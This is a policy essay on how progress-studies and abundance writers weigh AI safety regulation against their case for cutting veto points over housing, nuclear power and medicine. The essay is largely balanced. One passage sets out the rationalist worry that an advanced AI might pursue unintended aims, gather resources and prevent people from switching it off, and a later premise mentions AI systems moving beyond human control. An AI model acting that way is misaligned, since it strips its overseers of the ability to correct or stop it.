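# How progress studies and abundance writers divide over AI risk and AI regulation

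## The progress and abundance movements and their ties to rationalists

Progress studies is a movement of economists, writers, founders and researchers who ask how scientific, technological and economic progress happens and how to speed it up. The abundance movement is a mostly American political current whose members want government to make it easier to build housing, energy and infrastructure. Both overlap with the rationalists, a community that grew up around the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and the online forum LessWrong. Rationalists have long warned that advanced AI could cause a civilisation-scale catastrophe. The three groups mostly agree on housing, energy and science but disagree on AI regulation, which also divides members within the progress and abundance movements.

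### Where the movements came from

The name "Progress Studies" dates from July 2019, when the economist Tyler Cowen and Patrick Collison, a founder of the online payments company Stripe, proposed it as a new discipline in an essay in The Atlantic. Cowen posted the core of the essay on his blog, Marginal Revolution, as *We need a new science of progress* (2019). Cowen and Collison defined progress as the economic, technological, scientific, cultural and organisational advances that have raised living standards over the past couple of centuries. They argued that the people who study it are scattered. For example, psychometricians, sociologists, education researchers and even sports statisticians each know something about how to select and train the most talented students, but they don't go to the same conferences or publish in the same journals.

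Critics replied that historians and business schools already did this work, but the movement grew anyway. Collison's page of responses to the essay lists a new online magazine, Works in Progress, and several newsletters. Jason Crawford, a software engineer and startup founder who had been writing about the history of technology since early 2017, took the lead in organising the movement, and his blog, The Roots of Progress, became a nonprofit. In a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Jason Crawford on Progress Studies*, he said he began by asking how the gains of the last few centuries came about, why they took thousands of years to begin, and how to keep them going.

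Some of the movement's energy comes from a fear that the gains are already slowing. Cowen, the investor Peter Thiel and the economic historian Robert Gordon have all described a slowdown over roughly the past fifty years. Crawford doubted it at first but later agreed. Because growth compounds, an economy that grows 2% a year is four times as large after 70 years, while one that grows 3% is nearly eight times as large. Retelling the movement's story in *Notes From The Progress Studies Conference* on his blog Astral Codex Ten, the rationalist blogger Scott Alexander wrote that people would be twice as rich today if growth had kept its pre-1970 pace. He also reported a sceptic's view that the break around 1971 is mostly measurement error, since inflation changed at about the same time. Alexander found this plausible but wasn't convinced, because energy use shows the same break and isn't distorted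 by inflation.

The abundance movement began with *A Simple Plan to Solve All of America's Problems* (2022), an article in The Atlantic by the journalist Derek Thompson. After queuing for a COVID test in the winter of 2021–22, Thompson blamed the wait on regulators who had been slow to approve rapid tests and a government that had been slow to order them. He argued that policy had also caused shortages of doctors, homes, university places, railways and clean power. New York, for example, opened 28 subway stations between 1900 and 1904 but needed about 17 years to open three a century later. Thompson's "abundance agenda" was to increase the supply of essential goods before arguing over how to subsidise them.

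*Abundance* (Klein and Thompson, 2025) turned the agenda into a bestseller. Ezra Klein, a New York Times columnist, and Thompson argue that rules written to solve the problems of the 1970s now block the dense housing and green energy that the 2020s need. Thompson told Publishers Weekly, in *A Path Forward for Liberals*, that the project had become "a very self-critical analysis" of how liberals govern the cities and states they control.

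That audience is one difference between the movements. Ruy Teixeira, a political analyst who attended the progress movement's 2025 conference, found a more politically mixed crowd than at abundance gatherings, with more founders and investors and more people on the right who had no interest in the Democratic Party. The organisers quote his impressions on the page for Roots of Progress Institute's *Progress Conference 2026*. He also noticed enthusiasm for technology in general, whereas abundance Democrats tend to reserve theirs for favoured goals such as clean energy.

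### Vetocracy, and one building in San Francisco

Both movements use the political scientist Francis Fukuyama's term "vetocracy". In *The Decay of American Political Institutions* (2013), written for The American Interest, he used it for the process by which American checks and balances make "collective decision-making based on electoral majorities extremely difficult", because too many actors can stop a decision. In Britain the finance minister presents a budget and the House of Commons passes or rejects it in one vote, usually within a week or two. In Washington a budget spends months in overlapping committees, and lobbyists can try to influence it at every stage. Fukuyama also describes the dredging of Oakland's harbour. The port began planning it in the 1970s, but state and federal agencies all had to approve, opponents sued over each plan for dumping the spoil, and the final plan came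 only in 1994, at many times the original cost.

Fukuyama thought many of the aims of regulation were good and that markets would neglect them. He objected to pursuing them through lawsuits instead of a capable civil service, but did not conclude that government should regulate less. *How the Vetocracy Paralyzes Progress* (Rinehart, 2024), written by Will Rinehart for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, makes a related distinction between rules that govern conduct, which people should judge one by one on their merits, and the many points at which a neighbour, competitor or slow agency can stop a project. A person can accept strict rules and still dislike veto points, which matters a good deal for AI.

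A project at 469 Stevenson Street in San Francisco shows how veto points work. According to the state's record, CEQAnet's *469 Stevenson Street Project*, the developer, Build Inc., proposed to replace a 176-space car park with a 27-storey building of about 495 homes. The state's housing department counted 89 of them as affordable (California HCD, 2021).

Before the tower could go ahead, California's environmental law required the city to study its effects in an environmental impact report and the Planning Commission to certify that the report was adequate. The commission certified it, and opponents appealed, as the law allows, to the Board of Supervisors, the city's elected legislature. On 26 October 2021 the Board voted 8 to 3 to reverse the certification, as its *Motion M21-146* (2021) records. The supervisors faulted the report but did not formally reject the tower, which was blocked until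 a report was certified.

The local property site SocketSite, in *Dead Mid-Market Tower Slated to Be Approved* (2023), listed the stated faults as displacement of poorer residents, effects on historic buildings and the stability of the ground. Displacement was the one that motivated opponents. A writer for the local news site 48 Hills argued that luxury flats would push out the low-income community on nearby Sixth Street, but conceded that officials had no power to refuse the project for that reason, since they could rule only on the report.

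Within a month, the state housing department called the vote an "effective denial". YIMBY ("yes in my back yard") Law, a group that sues cities to get housing built, went to court. Its page *469 Stevenson* described the issue as whether cities could get round state housing law by "laundering project denials" through environmental reports. The suit failed. Meanwhile, the city's planners rewrote parts of the report and reopened it for public comment, and the housing department's *469 Stevenson* (2022) warned that any further delay might expose the city to state housing law's provisions on bad faith. On 20 April 2023 the Planning Commission certified the new report and approved what SFist's *Planning Commission Approves New Plan for Infamous Rejected 27-Story Residential Tower* (2023) called the same basic design. A further appeal period closed on 23 May with no appeals filed (San Francisco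 Planning Department, 2023).

SocketSite's editors had objected all along to headlines saying the supervisors had killed the tower, and had expected a delay of six months to a year. The tower did survive, but it took 18 months to get back to where it had been, and the people who might have lived there were not represented at any stage.

Klein has admitted that this last problem has no easy answer. He told Cowen in *Ezra Klein on the Abundance Agenda* (Conversations with Tyler, 2025) that the objection that troubles him most concerns voice. Hearings and lawsuits exist so that people can say a project will harm them, and he wants to preserve that. But those who turn up are current neighbours with time to spare, and in federal rulemaking they are mostly lobbyists. China built 23,000 miles of high-speed rail while California failed to build 500, but the Chinese government can also move anybody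 out of the way. Klein said a balance had to be struck but did not claim to know where it lies.

### Rationalists, effective altruists and the fear of AI

Members of the effective altruism movement try to use evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good. The movement has close ties to the rationalists and is a main source of funding for AI safety work. Its history is disputed. *The EA-Progress Studies War is Here, and It's a Constructive Dialogue!* is a June 2024 exchange of letters between Crawford and Clara Collier, editor of the magazine Asterisk, who shares an office with much of Berkeley's AI safety community. In Crawford's account, the movement developed through a chain of deductions. The philosopher Peter Singer argued that people should give to the desperately poor, others built spreadsheets to compare charities, and then philosophers included future generations in the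 calculation and concluded that preventing human extinction mattered most.

Collier replied that the strands were separate from the start. Between roughly 2007 and 2009, philosophers at Oxford were setting up Giving What We Can, then focused on global poverty, two founders in America were developing the charity evaluator GiveWell, and Yudkowsky was debating the economist Robin Hanson over whether superintelligent AI would lead to human extinction. On her account, the people worried about AI joined forces with the people evaluating charities, and their worry did not grow out of that work.

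Developers train modern AI systems on data and feedback instead of writing them line by line, and they have no reliable way to check what aims a system has learned. This matters little while the system is weak, but rationalists worry that a superintelligence, a system far better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks, might pursue an aim that its makers never intended. Gathering resources and preventing people from switching it off would help it achieve almost any aim. AI systems that can do AI research could also build their successors faster than people could study them, which rationalists call an intelligence explosion. Even a system that follows instructions perfectly could help a small group make a pandemic virus. Engineers in most fields learn from accidents, but rationalists fear that nobody would be able to try again after the first large accident with a superintelligence, so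 they want precautions in place before anyone builds one.

### What they have in common

On most other subjects these people want similar things. Crawford's list of policies in the Asterisk exchange and Thompson's in his 2022 essay nearly match. Both want cities to allow much more housing ("We're basically all YIMBYs," Crawford wrote of the progress movement). Both think the U.S. Food and Drug Administration makes it too hard to bring good medicines to market. They also want regulators to let companies build nuclear plants, and they want more skilled immigrants and more research, though Crawford puts more weight on trying new ways to fund it.

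Rationalists and effective altruists share much of this. Collier called the overregulation of American nuclear power "a terrible policy mistake" and noted that Open Philanthropy, then the largest effective altruist funder, made grants for innovation policy and for metascience, the study of how to do science better. Alexander explained how regulation keeps nuclear power expensive. American regulators require nuclear plants to keep radiation "as low as reasonably achievable". If a company designs a plant that is twice as safe as existing ones and costs half as much, the regulator can reason that the company now has money to spare and demand more safety features until the new plant costs as much as the old. Under that rule nuclear power can never get cheaper, and utilities keep burning coal, which kills far more people. Alexander proposed replacing this standard with a fixed target written into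 law, perhaps a thousand times safer than coal, and letting builders keep any savings once they met it.

He was reporting from the first Progress Conference, in 2024, and stressed that it was not a libertarian event. Everybody he heard wanted safety and environmental rules, but thought the existing ones were so badly designed that they harmed both safety and the environment. Supersonic flight was a favourite example. In 1973 the US Federal Aviation Administration banned civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over land because of the noise, and at the time of the conference the ban still covered newer designs whose boom is barely audible.

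The people overlap as well. Thompson's reading list on abundance includes writing by Crawford and by Nikki Teran of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. Teran's entry is about preparing for pandemics, a major concern of effective altruists. The speakers announced for the 2026 Progress Conference include Cowen, Crawford and Kevin Esvelt, an MIT biologist whose work on guarding against engineered pandemics Collier presents as a model. Another is Scott Wiener, the California state senator behind several housing laws and SB 1047, the AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024.

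All three editions of the conference were set for Lighthaven, a Berkeley campus that the attendee Arun Rao, in *Inside the Minds Building the Future* (2025), described as run by effective altruists and rationalists. More than 350 people came in 2025, according to Roots of Progress Institute's *Announcing Progress Conference 2026*, and the organisers planned for about 400 invited guests on 8–11 October 2026, with AI safety on the programme alongside biosecurity and supply chains. At the first conference, Alexander had expected to meet natural enthusiasts for faster AI, but most of the people he talked to were worried about safety and supported AI anyway, out of what he called "some generic loyalty to Progress". He acknowledged that his choice of conversations might have skewed the sample.

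### Fragile or inevitable

Temperament is part of the reason people with so much in common still split over AI. Crawford, who admitted he was oversimplifying, wrote to Collier that effective altruists worry about what could go wrong with a new technology, while his own movement gets excited about what could go right. He doubted that argument could do much to change this. He also thought the two groups work in opposite directions. Effective altruists start from a principle, reason down to a conclusion and trust educated experts to carry it out. Progress people came to the subject separately, from history or from a dislike of stagnation, and prefer to let many people try things and see what survives.

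Effective altruists and progress writers disagree about how easily progress stops, and this difference has the clearest bearing on policy. According to Crawford, effective altruists see progress as almost unstoppable, so people could at most slow it slightly and gain a decade or two in which to prevent disaster. Progress writers see it as fragile, because inventive periods before the Industrial Revolution were brief and died out, and they see the last fifty years as a warning. If progress is almost unstoppable, a safety rule delays AI by a few years and gives people time to prepare. But if progress is fragile, the same rule might do to AI what regulation did to nuclear power, and the loss might be permanent.

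Collier accepted part of this. She thought the fear of nuclear power in the 1970s had grown out of reasonable fears about nuclear weapons and fallout, and she could "easily see" AI safety advocates making a similar mistake, because people who raise an alarm can't control how strongly others respond. She was less persuaded by nostalgia for a confident age. Electrification, cars, plastics and radio came mostly from the 1880s to the 1930s, when people were very anxious about technology, and she suspected that the optimism of the 1950s came more from stability than from rapid change.

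Neither of them disputed that bad rules had crippled nuclear power. Progress and abundance writers disagree about laws that make an AI company test a model, disclose its dangers or wait for a regulator's consent. Some see such laws as adding another veto point like those that held up 495 homes on a car park, while others think advanced AI is dangerous enough that somebody should have the power to say no.

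## How the case against vetocracy is applied to AI rules

Writers who treat AI safety laws as new veto points usually argue from older industries, above all nuclear power and medicine. *The Enemies of Progress*, a polemical essay, makes the jump in a few lines. It begins with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, and the "invisible graveyard" of patients who died while the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) held up a medicine. It then turns to the regulation it sees "tangling up AI". Behind comparisons like this lies a general account of how regulators go wrong:

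1. People blame a regulator for harm it allows and hardly ever for a benefit it delays.
2. Its officials therefore ask for more proof than the danger warrants.
3. Accidents and lawsuits add requirements, and few people have a reason to campaign for removing one.
4. Established companies learn to meet the requirements, while newcomers struggle to afford them.
5. The people who would have gained don't know what they missed, so they don't complain, and officials go on hearing mostly from those who want more caution.

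This account predicts that in any agency with the power to refuse, even capable, well-meaning officials will gradually come to refuse too often. Its supporters therefore think they can apply it to AI without first settling how dangerous AI is. The account explains some of the older industries better than others.

### Blame and proof

Drug approval is the example that fits best. In September 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Under a 1938 law, a company could sell a new drug unless the FDA objected within a fixed period. Frances Kelsey, the FDA official reviewing the application, kept asking for more safety data until doctors abroad linked the drug to severe birth defects. Thalidomide harmed more than 10,000 babies worldwide but very few in the United States. President Kennedy gave Kelsey a medal, and in 1962 Congress required companies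 to get the FDA's approval before selling a new drug and to prove that it was effective as well as safe.

Kelsey was right, and any fair version of the argument has to acknowledge that. The complaint is about the delays that came afterwards. By the 1980s the FDA often took more than two years to review an application, on top of the years companies spent on trials. In 1992 Congress let the agency charge companies fees to pay for more reviewers, in exchange for meeting deadlines. It now aims to decide on a standard new drug within ten months of accepting the file and on an urgent one within six. The FDA had grown more cautious, but the fees and deadlines reversed much of that.

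The COVID vaccine shows how hard it is to estimate the harm from the delays that remain. Pfizer and BioNTech applied for emergency authorisation on 20 November 2020 and the FDA granted it on 11 December, while around 2,000 Americans a day were dying of the disease. Three weeks was extraordinarily quick for the agency, but critics object that it spent part of that time waiting for a scheduled meeting of outside advisers. The harm can't be calculated by multiplying the daily deaths by the days of delay, because the first doses were scarce and took weeks to protect anyone.

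Congress has more or less accepted the point about blame in nuclear power. When the NRC opened in 1975, its mandate was to protect the public, and it had no duty to consider the loss when electricity went ungenerated. In 2024 Congress ordered it to rewrite its mission statement so that licensing would not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear energy.

### Requirements that pile up

The clearest case of accumulation is environmental review. The National Environmental Policy Act, in force since 1970, requires federal agencies to study the effects of major projects before they build, fund or permit them. In 1981 the White House Council on Environmental Quality, which oversees the process, advised that the full study, called an environmental impact statement, should take about 12 months even for a large and complex energy project. In 2020 the council reported that the 1,276 statements finished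 between 2010 and 2018 had taken four and a half years on average, with a median of three and a half, and that a quarter had taken more than six.

No legislature voted for that increase. The act gives nobody the power to refuse a project on environmental grounds, but opponents can sue over anything a statement omits, so agencies learned to include everything. The San Francisco supervisors used a similar tactic, under California's own law, against the tower at 469 Stevenson Street.

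These averages cover only the hard cases, since fewer than one federal decision in a hundred needs a full environmental impact statement. Agencies clear the great majority through standing exemptions. But the projects that need a statement include many of the power lines and railways that abundance writers most want.

Nuclear designers faced a similar problem. The NRC certified Westinghouse's AP1000 reactor design in 2006. In 2009, in response to the attacks of September 2001, it required designers of new reactors to assess what would happen if a large airliner hit the building. Few people would call that requirement silly, but it came after the AP1000 had been certified. Westinghouse reworked the reactor's outer shield, and the NRC approved the revised design at the end of 2011.

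For about fifty years it was fair to say that requirements were rarely removed, but that is less true now. In 2023 Congress limited most environmental impact statements to two years and 150 pages. In 2025 the Supreme Court told judges to defer more to agencies about what an environmental review must cover, and President Trump ordered the NRC to decide on new reactors within 18 months. Repeal is possible, but it took an organised movement and half a century of examples.

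### Who copes and who never knows

The evidence that incumbents benefit is more mixed. A company that submits a new drug with clinical data now pays the FDA more than $4 million, which is trivial for Pfizer but a lot for a firm with no products, although a small company can get its first fee waived. NuScale, a newcomer designing a small reactor, said it spent over $500 million preparing its application. In 2005, Congress exempted many oil and gas wells from detailed environmental review, but geothermal companies, which drilled similar wells and had less lobbying power, went without an equivalent exemption for years.

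Strict licensing does not always shut out small firms or protect established ones. Small biotechnology companies discover many new drugs, then sell them to, or share them with, larger firms that know how to apply for approval. Westinghouse, a long-established reactor builder, went bankrupt in 2017 while building a design the NRC had approved.

The claim that nobody sees the losses is true of the family that would have lived at 469 Stevenson Street, or of a patient whose disease has no drug because no company thought the trials worth the cost. It is false when the losers know who they are, as people with AIDS did. They knew that experimental drugs existed and that they might die before the FDA approved them. In October 1988 more than a thousand activists protested at the agency's headquarters, and in 1992 it adopted a rule allowing earlier approval of drugs for serious illnesses based on preliminary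 measures. Once the losses were visible, the agency's incentives changed as the theory implies, and in the direction the theory's supporters want.

### What happened to nuclear power

*The Enemies of Progress* wrongly says that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has banned new nuclear plants for 50 years. Between 2012 and 2018 the commission issued licences to build and run 14 new reactors, and companies have finished two of them, both at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. Licensing that pair took just under four years. Building them took about twelve more, and the cost rose from roughly $14 billion to over $30 billion. Regulation accounts for some of the expense, because inspectors apply the rules at every stage of construction and utilities budget for the trouble they expect. The other 12 reactors also had licences, but most lacked investors because cheap natural gas had made them uneconomic.

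Some writers also trace the rules to fear, but they draw different lessons from it. *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* (Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley, 2024), a paper for the Abundance Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation of technology, argues that fear of nuclear weapons spread into a general fear of nuclear power and radiation and stifled cheap energy for decades. Collier, the Asterisk editor, gives much the same history but takes it as a warning to AI safety advocates about their own alarms, while the Abundance Institute's writers see the fear as a mistake that politicians should have resisted.

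Accidents then made the rules stricter. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission stopped issuing operating licences for about a year and ordered changes at existing plants. Justified fear of nuclear bombs and meltdowns harmed the industry at least as much as officials' habits did. If AI accidents would also lead to the harshest rules, people who want AI to develop quickly have a strong reason to prevent the first serious one. Opposing every rule proposed before an accident may leave the industry with worse rules afterwards.

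### The technopanic argument

Weiss-Blatt and her co-authors use "technopanic" to mean an intense public and political reaction to a new technology. They argue that fear crowds out discussion of ordinary harms and pushes politicians into extreme measures, though they don't claim that AI is harmless. They trace how this fear spreads from researchers and companies through newspapers to legislators.

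They divide the people who spread fear of AI into two groups. Effective altruist organisations, in their account, run "Panic-as-a-Business", claiming that AI may wipe out humanity and that resources should therefore go to their field. AI companies, they say, practise "AI Panic Marketing", advertising the power of their products by warning that they could end the world. Newspapers then pass the fear on because readers want it. An editor at the Guardian reported that worst-case stories about AI drew five times as many readers as best-case ones. Legislation followed, with over 90 AI bills in state legislatures and Congress by mid-2023, and nearly 600 in the states and nearly 100 in Congress by April 2024.

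The paper has some good evidence about publicity. It cites interviews with early signatories of the March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, most of whom did not share the letter's apocalyptic fears. Its polling evidence is weaker. In the Monmouth University surveys it quotes, the share of Americans worried that AI could threaten human existence rose from 44% in 2015 to 56% in 2023. But ChatGPT came out between the two surveys, and the same rise would appear if people had learned more about AI.

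The historical parallels also support the paper's argument less than it needs. In 1951 the philosopher Bertrand Russell predicted the end of human life unless a single world government took control of the major weapons. The paper replies that the world rejected his advice and has since managed nuclear weapons mostly peacefully and voluntarily. But governments signed a treaty against their spread, they send inspectors into one another's nuclear facilities, and they license almost everybody who handles the material. Strict control was necessary, even though a world government was not.

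The paper also uses electricity as an example, describing an early panic and saying that people soon learned the benefits because policymakers did not act on their fears. Crawford gives another explanation in his exchange with Collier. Underwriters Laboratories, a private testing body, spent years in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries developing standards for electrical parts, building materials and firefighting equipment, and Crawford credits its work with a dramatic fall in fires. He argues that people stopped fearing electricity partly because engineers had made it less dangerous. He compares METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, to Underwriters Laboratories.

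The paper advises policymakers to act on actual harms and leave hypothetical ones alone. That is reasonable advice for fake images or fraud, but for catastrophes it assumes there would be time to respond to the first actual harm, which is the point in dispute.

### Permission slips

James Pethokoukis, a policy analyst at the American Enterprise Institute who writes a pro-growth newsletter, applies the case against vetocracy to AI. In *AI frontier models as America's new frontier* (1 August 2026), he charges that "the AI safety establishment is already printing the permission slips". He thinks ordinary people object to new data centres because they use land, water and power, while professional activists see opposing them as a handy way to attack AI itself and, behind that, human freedom and material progress. He says the interests that demanded social upheaval over climate change now present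 AI as the final enemy of the species, though he adds that carbon pollution is a real problem.

This is mostly an argument about motives. Even if he is right about every activist, the chance that an advanced system helps somebody build a pandemic virus is unchanged. His comparison to a permission slip makes a better point. A child without a slip stays behind, whatever the trip's merits, and a regulator that must consent before release has the same power over a company. *AI needs a report card, not a Washington permission slip* (Pethokoukis 2026) had proposed an alternative in May, a "report card" for models.

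*An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* applies the argument about drug approval to AI more carefully. It questions what it would mean for a model to be "proven safe" before release, who would define safety and how long the proof would take. It argues that any evaluation should also count the harms of delay, such as slower diagnoses and hospitals with weaker defences against hackers. It accepts voluntary testing, shared standards and a quick government response to concrete threats. The Center for Data Innovation's *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* (2026) similarly prefers a government body that works with companies on technical evaluation to a permanent approval system.

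A mandatory test need not require companies to get government permission to release a model, however. In June 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) commented on a proposed framework under which the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, would have to evaluate the most capable models before release but could not block them. If the testers missed their deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. This is close to American drug law between 1938 and 1962, when a company could sell a new drug if the FDA did not object in time. The institute's worry was the opposite of Pethokoukis's, that such a test would bind companies only to the extent that the testers had the staff and tools to finish on time.

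Environmental review suggests another danger in the same design. The required studies carried no power to refuse a project, but they still delayed projects for years because outsiders could challenge their quality in court. Whether an AI evaluation becomes a veto may depend less on the testers' formal powers than on whether a rival or campaign group can sue over a badly done evaluation, and whether the deadline still holds if they do.

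The closest thing to a requirement that AI companies get government permission in 2026 came from the Trump administration. *What Should Be Done*, an essay from that June, describes how an executive order set up a testing programme that was voluntary on paper. The administration then temporarily withdrew public access to Fable, Anthropic's newest model, over security fears, and OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small set of American companies at the government's request. The essay calls this licensing in practice and complains that nobody, including the administration, knows the requirements. The episode is strong evidence for Pethokoukis's worry about informal power, but weaker evidence about the AI safety establishment, because the restrictions came from a White House acting on security grounds.

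### Baptists and bootleggers

The economist Bruce Yandle devised the theory of regulation that critics of AI safety laws cite most. In his example, a law that closes liquor shops on Sundays suits both Baptists, who think drinking on Sunday is wrong, and bootleggers, who get a day without legal competition. The Baptists supply the moral case, and the bootleggers supply money and persistence. Rules with both kinds of support last especially long.

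Yandle himself applied it to AI in Reason's *AI's Cozy Crony Capitalism*. In May 2023 Sam Altman, head of OpenAI, asked the Senate for an agency that would license powerful AI systems and could revoke those licences. Microsoft and Google also called for regulation. Yandle allowed that Altman's concern might be sincere, but noted that a company that helps write the standards gets a head start on others who must meet them. He was most alarmed by the close cooperation spreading between AI companies, officials and interest groups, in which rivals learn each other's plans while the government looks on. He thought older-style rules, fixed in advance, would leave companies freer to compete. His view is in tension with that of the Center for Data Innovation, which recommends collaboration as the safer alternative to a regulator with power.

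The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, makes the version of this argument that is most generous to safety advocates. It calls many of them "undoubtedly sincere" but argues that their good faith makes no difference to the result, because compliance costs weigh most on small firms and lawmakers who understand little about AI rely on the companies for expertise. The same essay reports that the lead at the technological frontier had passed among five or six companies, with about ten more close behind, and that quality-adjusted prices had fallen by around 80% since 2023. Competition that strong gives companies a motive for regulatory capture, but they had evidently not achieved it.

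AI companies don't always ask for more rules. *Reverse Regulatory Capture*, a post on LessWrong, points out that OpenAI lobbied the European Union to weaken its AI law so that its GPT models would escape the "high risk" category. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) examined how large AI companies influence government and found that complaints about red tape and claims that regulation stifles innovation were among the arguments most often used to justify that influence. A company can capture a regulator by writing its rules or by making sure there aren't any. The theory of bootleggers and Baptists gives lawmakers a reason to check who gains from each clause, but it can't settle whether a rule's sincere supporters are right about the danger.

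### Andreessen, and Crawford's objection

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm a16z, which invests in AI companies, combined these arguments in two 2023 essays and went further than the others. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, published in June, he called developing AI a moral obligation. He also used the Baptists and bootleggers, describing the Baptists as devout people who really thought alcohol was ruining America and the bootleggers as criminals who stood to get rich from a ban (Fortune, 2023). His main example was the 2010 banking reform. Reformers wanted to break up banks that were "too big to fail", but those banks are now much larger.

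Andreessen added that people paid to worry about AI are also bootleggers, and compared the movement to an apocalypse cult. By the same test, he has a stake in the opposite conclusion, as a venture capitalist with AI investments. He acknowledged that identifying motives is not enough, and argued on the merits that AI is mathematics and code that people own and control, and that it no more has goals than a toaster does. He also asked what observation would prove the fear of extinction wrong. He accepted that AI will help criminals, terrorists and hostile states, but proposed dealing with these threats through existing criminal law and by using AI for defence. He thought the greatest danger was that China would win the AI race.

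Andreessen (2023) made the strongest claim in October, writing in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* that any slowing of AI "will cost lives", and that deaths a blocked AI would have averted are "a form of murder". There is a serious argument behind the rhetoric. If AI would find treatments or prevent car crashes, then people die during each month of delay who would otherwise have lived, and an official who causes the delay is responsible for their deaths in the same way as one who approves a poisonous drug. A regulator who accepts this argument has to count these unseen losses and can no longer treat waiting as the safe choice.

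But Andreessen treats the deaths from delay as a fact and the deaths from a catastrophe as superstition, although both are forecasts about technology that doesn't exist yet. The question of what would falsify the fear of extinction applies equally to the predicted cures. And if a preventable death is murder when caution causes it, it's hard to see why one caused by haste wouldn't be. The argument shows that delay needs a justification, but not that no justification exists.

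The manifesto lists "vetocracy" among its enemies, alongside the precautionary principle, which holds that a possible danger justifies restraint before it is proved. Andreessen wrote that the principle was invented to stop civilian nuclear power, but historians usually trace it to West German environmental policy in the 1970s, where air pollution was a central concern. Pethokoukis defended the essay in *Critics of Marc Andreessen's Techno-Optimist Manifesto fail basic economics*. He thought it was a caricature to say the essay showed blind faith in markets, and pointed to a line in which Andreessen disclaims utopia.

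Crawford objected for a different reason, and as an ally. The manifesto's list of "patron saints" begins with the pseudonymous founder of effective accelerationism, an online movement for speeding up technology, above all AI. Late in 2023, Crawford wrote that he loved the movement's mood but found little else in it. He argued that the public already fears technology and will never accept a cavalier attitude to it, so defenders of progress need real answers about risk and governance. He thought they should make the best case they can and face the counterarguments honestly. He also saw safety as something engineers and institutions achieve, and therefore as part of progress.

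He applies this view to AI in his comments to Collier. He accepts nearly all of the case against regulators but still thinks models need thorough testing before release and monitoring afterwards. He opposes a new agency that must approve each system, especially one that sees its job as making sure they are "proven safe".

### Aviation, and what carries over

Collier told him that competent, knowledgeable regulators can be good for an industry, citing aviation as an example. Aviation is a hard case for the theory because it has every feature that the theory says should have ruined it. An article on Lawfare, a site about law and national security, explains that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve a new aircraft before it flies, and that further rules cover pilots, maintenance and passengers. American airlines went almost sixteen years, from February 2009 to January 2025,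 without a major fatal crash, and people buy tickets without wondering whether the aircraft is safe.

The FAA's record has flaws even apart from its supersonic ban. It let Boeing's own employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX, two of which crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In that case the FAA had too little independence from Boeing, a problem that is only a small part of the standard argument against regulators.

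Aviation had agreed tests. Engineers know how much load a wing must bear, and investigators use each crash to make a specific correction. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell consider whether "approval regulation", which ties a licence to the results of required experiments, would suit the most advanced AI. They think simply copying it would work badly, because the product is hard to define when many companies adapt the same model, and the possible harms are too uncertain for a regulator to know which experiments would test for them.

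The problem of ever-growing demands for proof therefore applies to AI too, and may be worse there. A drug company knows roughly what an adequate trial looks like, but an AI company told to prove that its model can't cause a disaster has no clear standard for when it has proved enough. The secret criteria of June 2026 show what an official can do without such a standard. Defining the tests, which is itself safety work, may solve the problem.

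The argument that officials are blamed more for allowing harm than for blocking something useful applies only partly to AI. Officials who permit an AI disaster would certainly suffer for it. But the AI industry's wealth and access to presidents, and the fear that China will develop advanced AI first, push officials to hurry, and drug patients in 1962 had no equivalent of either. Some losses from restricting AI are also easier to see, though no one can see what a model that was never trained would have done. Users notice at once when the government withdraws a model they were using last week, whereas few patients hear about a drug that never reached them.

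The claims that AI rules will pile up and that large companies will come to like them are predictions. The laws are too new to test either one, and AI companies have lobbied both for and against regulation. The history of environmental review is a good reason to write deadlines and expiry dates into a law from the start, and the reforms since 2023 show how long it takes to add them later.

The argument's biggest assumption, which its numbered steps leave out, is that AI's worst mistakes would be no larger than those in the industries it cites. People can survive and study those industries' mistakes. The FDA can recall a drug and the FAA can ground an aircraft, so a bad approval does limited damage, and decades of excess caution may well do more.

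## Why some pro-growth writers treat AI as an exception

Some writers want fewer veto points over housing, reactors and medicines, and also want somebody outside the AI companies to have the power to stop them. They don't expect AI regulators to be wiser than the officials who oversaw nuclear power, but they doubt that people could recover from AI's worst mistakes. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

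1. People learn to use a new technology safely by trying it, which works as long as they survive the errors and can correct them.
2. Some failures of very advanced AI might kill too many people, or put AI systems too far beyond human control, for anybody to correct them.
3. Those failures would harm people who never agreed to take the risk.
4. So the usual presumption against prior restraint, meaning rules that stop an activity before it has harmed anybody, is weaker for AI systems that could fail in this way.

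The conclusion doesn't justify licensing a chatbot that books dental appointments, and it doesn't show that any particular rule would work. Someone could accept every step of the argument and still oppose a licensing agency because they think its officials couldn't tell a dangerous model from a safe one.

Factories and lorries, like AI, expose people to risks they never agreed to, and they do harm some of them. Governments mostly let them operate and make the owners pay afterwards. That deters carelessness only if the company can afford the damages and the victims are alive to claim them, and both conditions might fail if an AI system helped somebody start a pandemic.

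### Writers who want both

Michael Nielsen, a scientist, wrote with Patrick Collison in 2018 about the falling returns to research. His talk on the risks of superintelligence, *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026), begins with an expert mistake that harmed outsiders, the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test that the United States carried out at Bikini Atoll in 1954. The designers expected a blast of 6 megatons and got 15, because a form of lithium that they had assumed was inert fed the explosion. The fallout killed people, though the number is disputed, and exposed more than a thousand to serious radiation. The world survived and the designers corrected their calculations, but writers who treat AI as an exception fear a similar mistake that nobody would be in a position to correct.

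Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Washington think tank Foundation for American Innovation, argued in a 2024 list of ninety-five theses on AI that one can be an "accelerationist" about housing, transport, health care, space and nearly everything else and still worry about AI. He wanted the government to require safety tests and disclosures from companies that spend more than $100 million on the computing needed to train a new model. He based the threshold on computing power because it is simple to measure, though it is an imperfect guide to what a model can do, and he meant the rule to be temporary.

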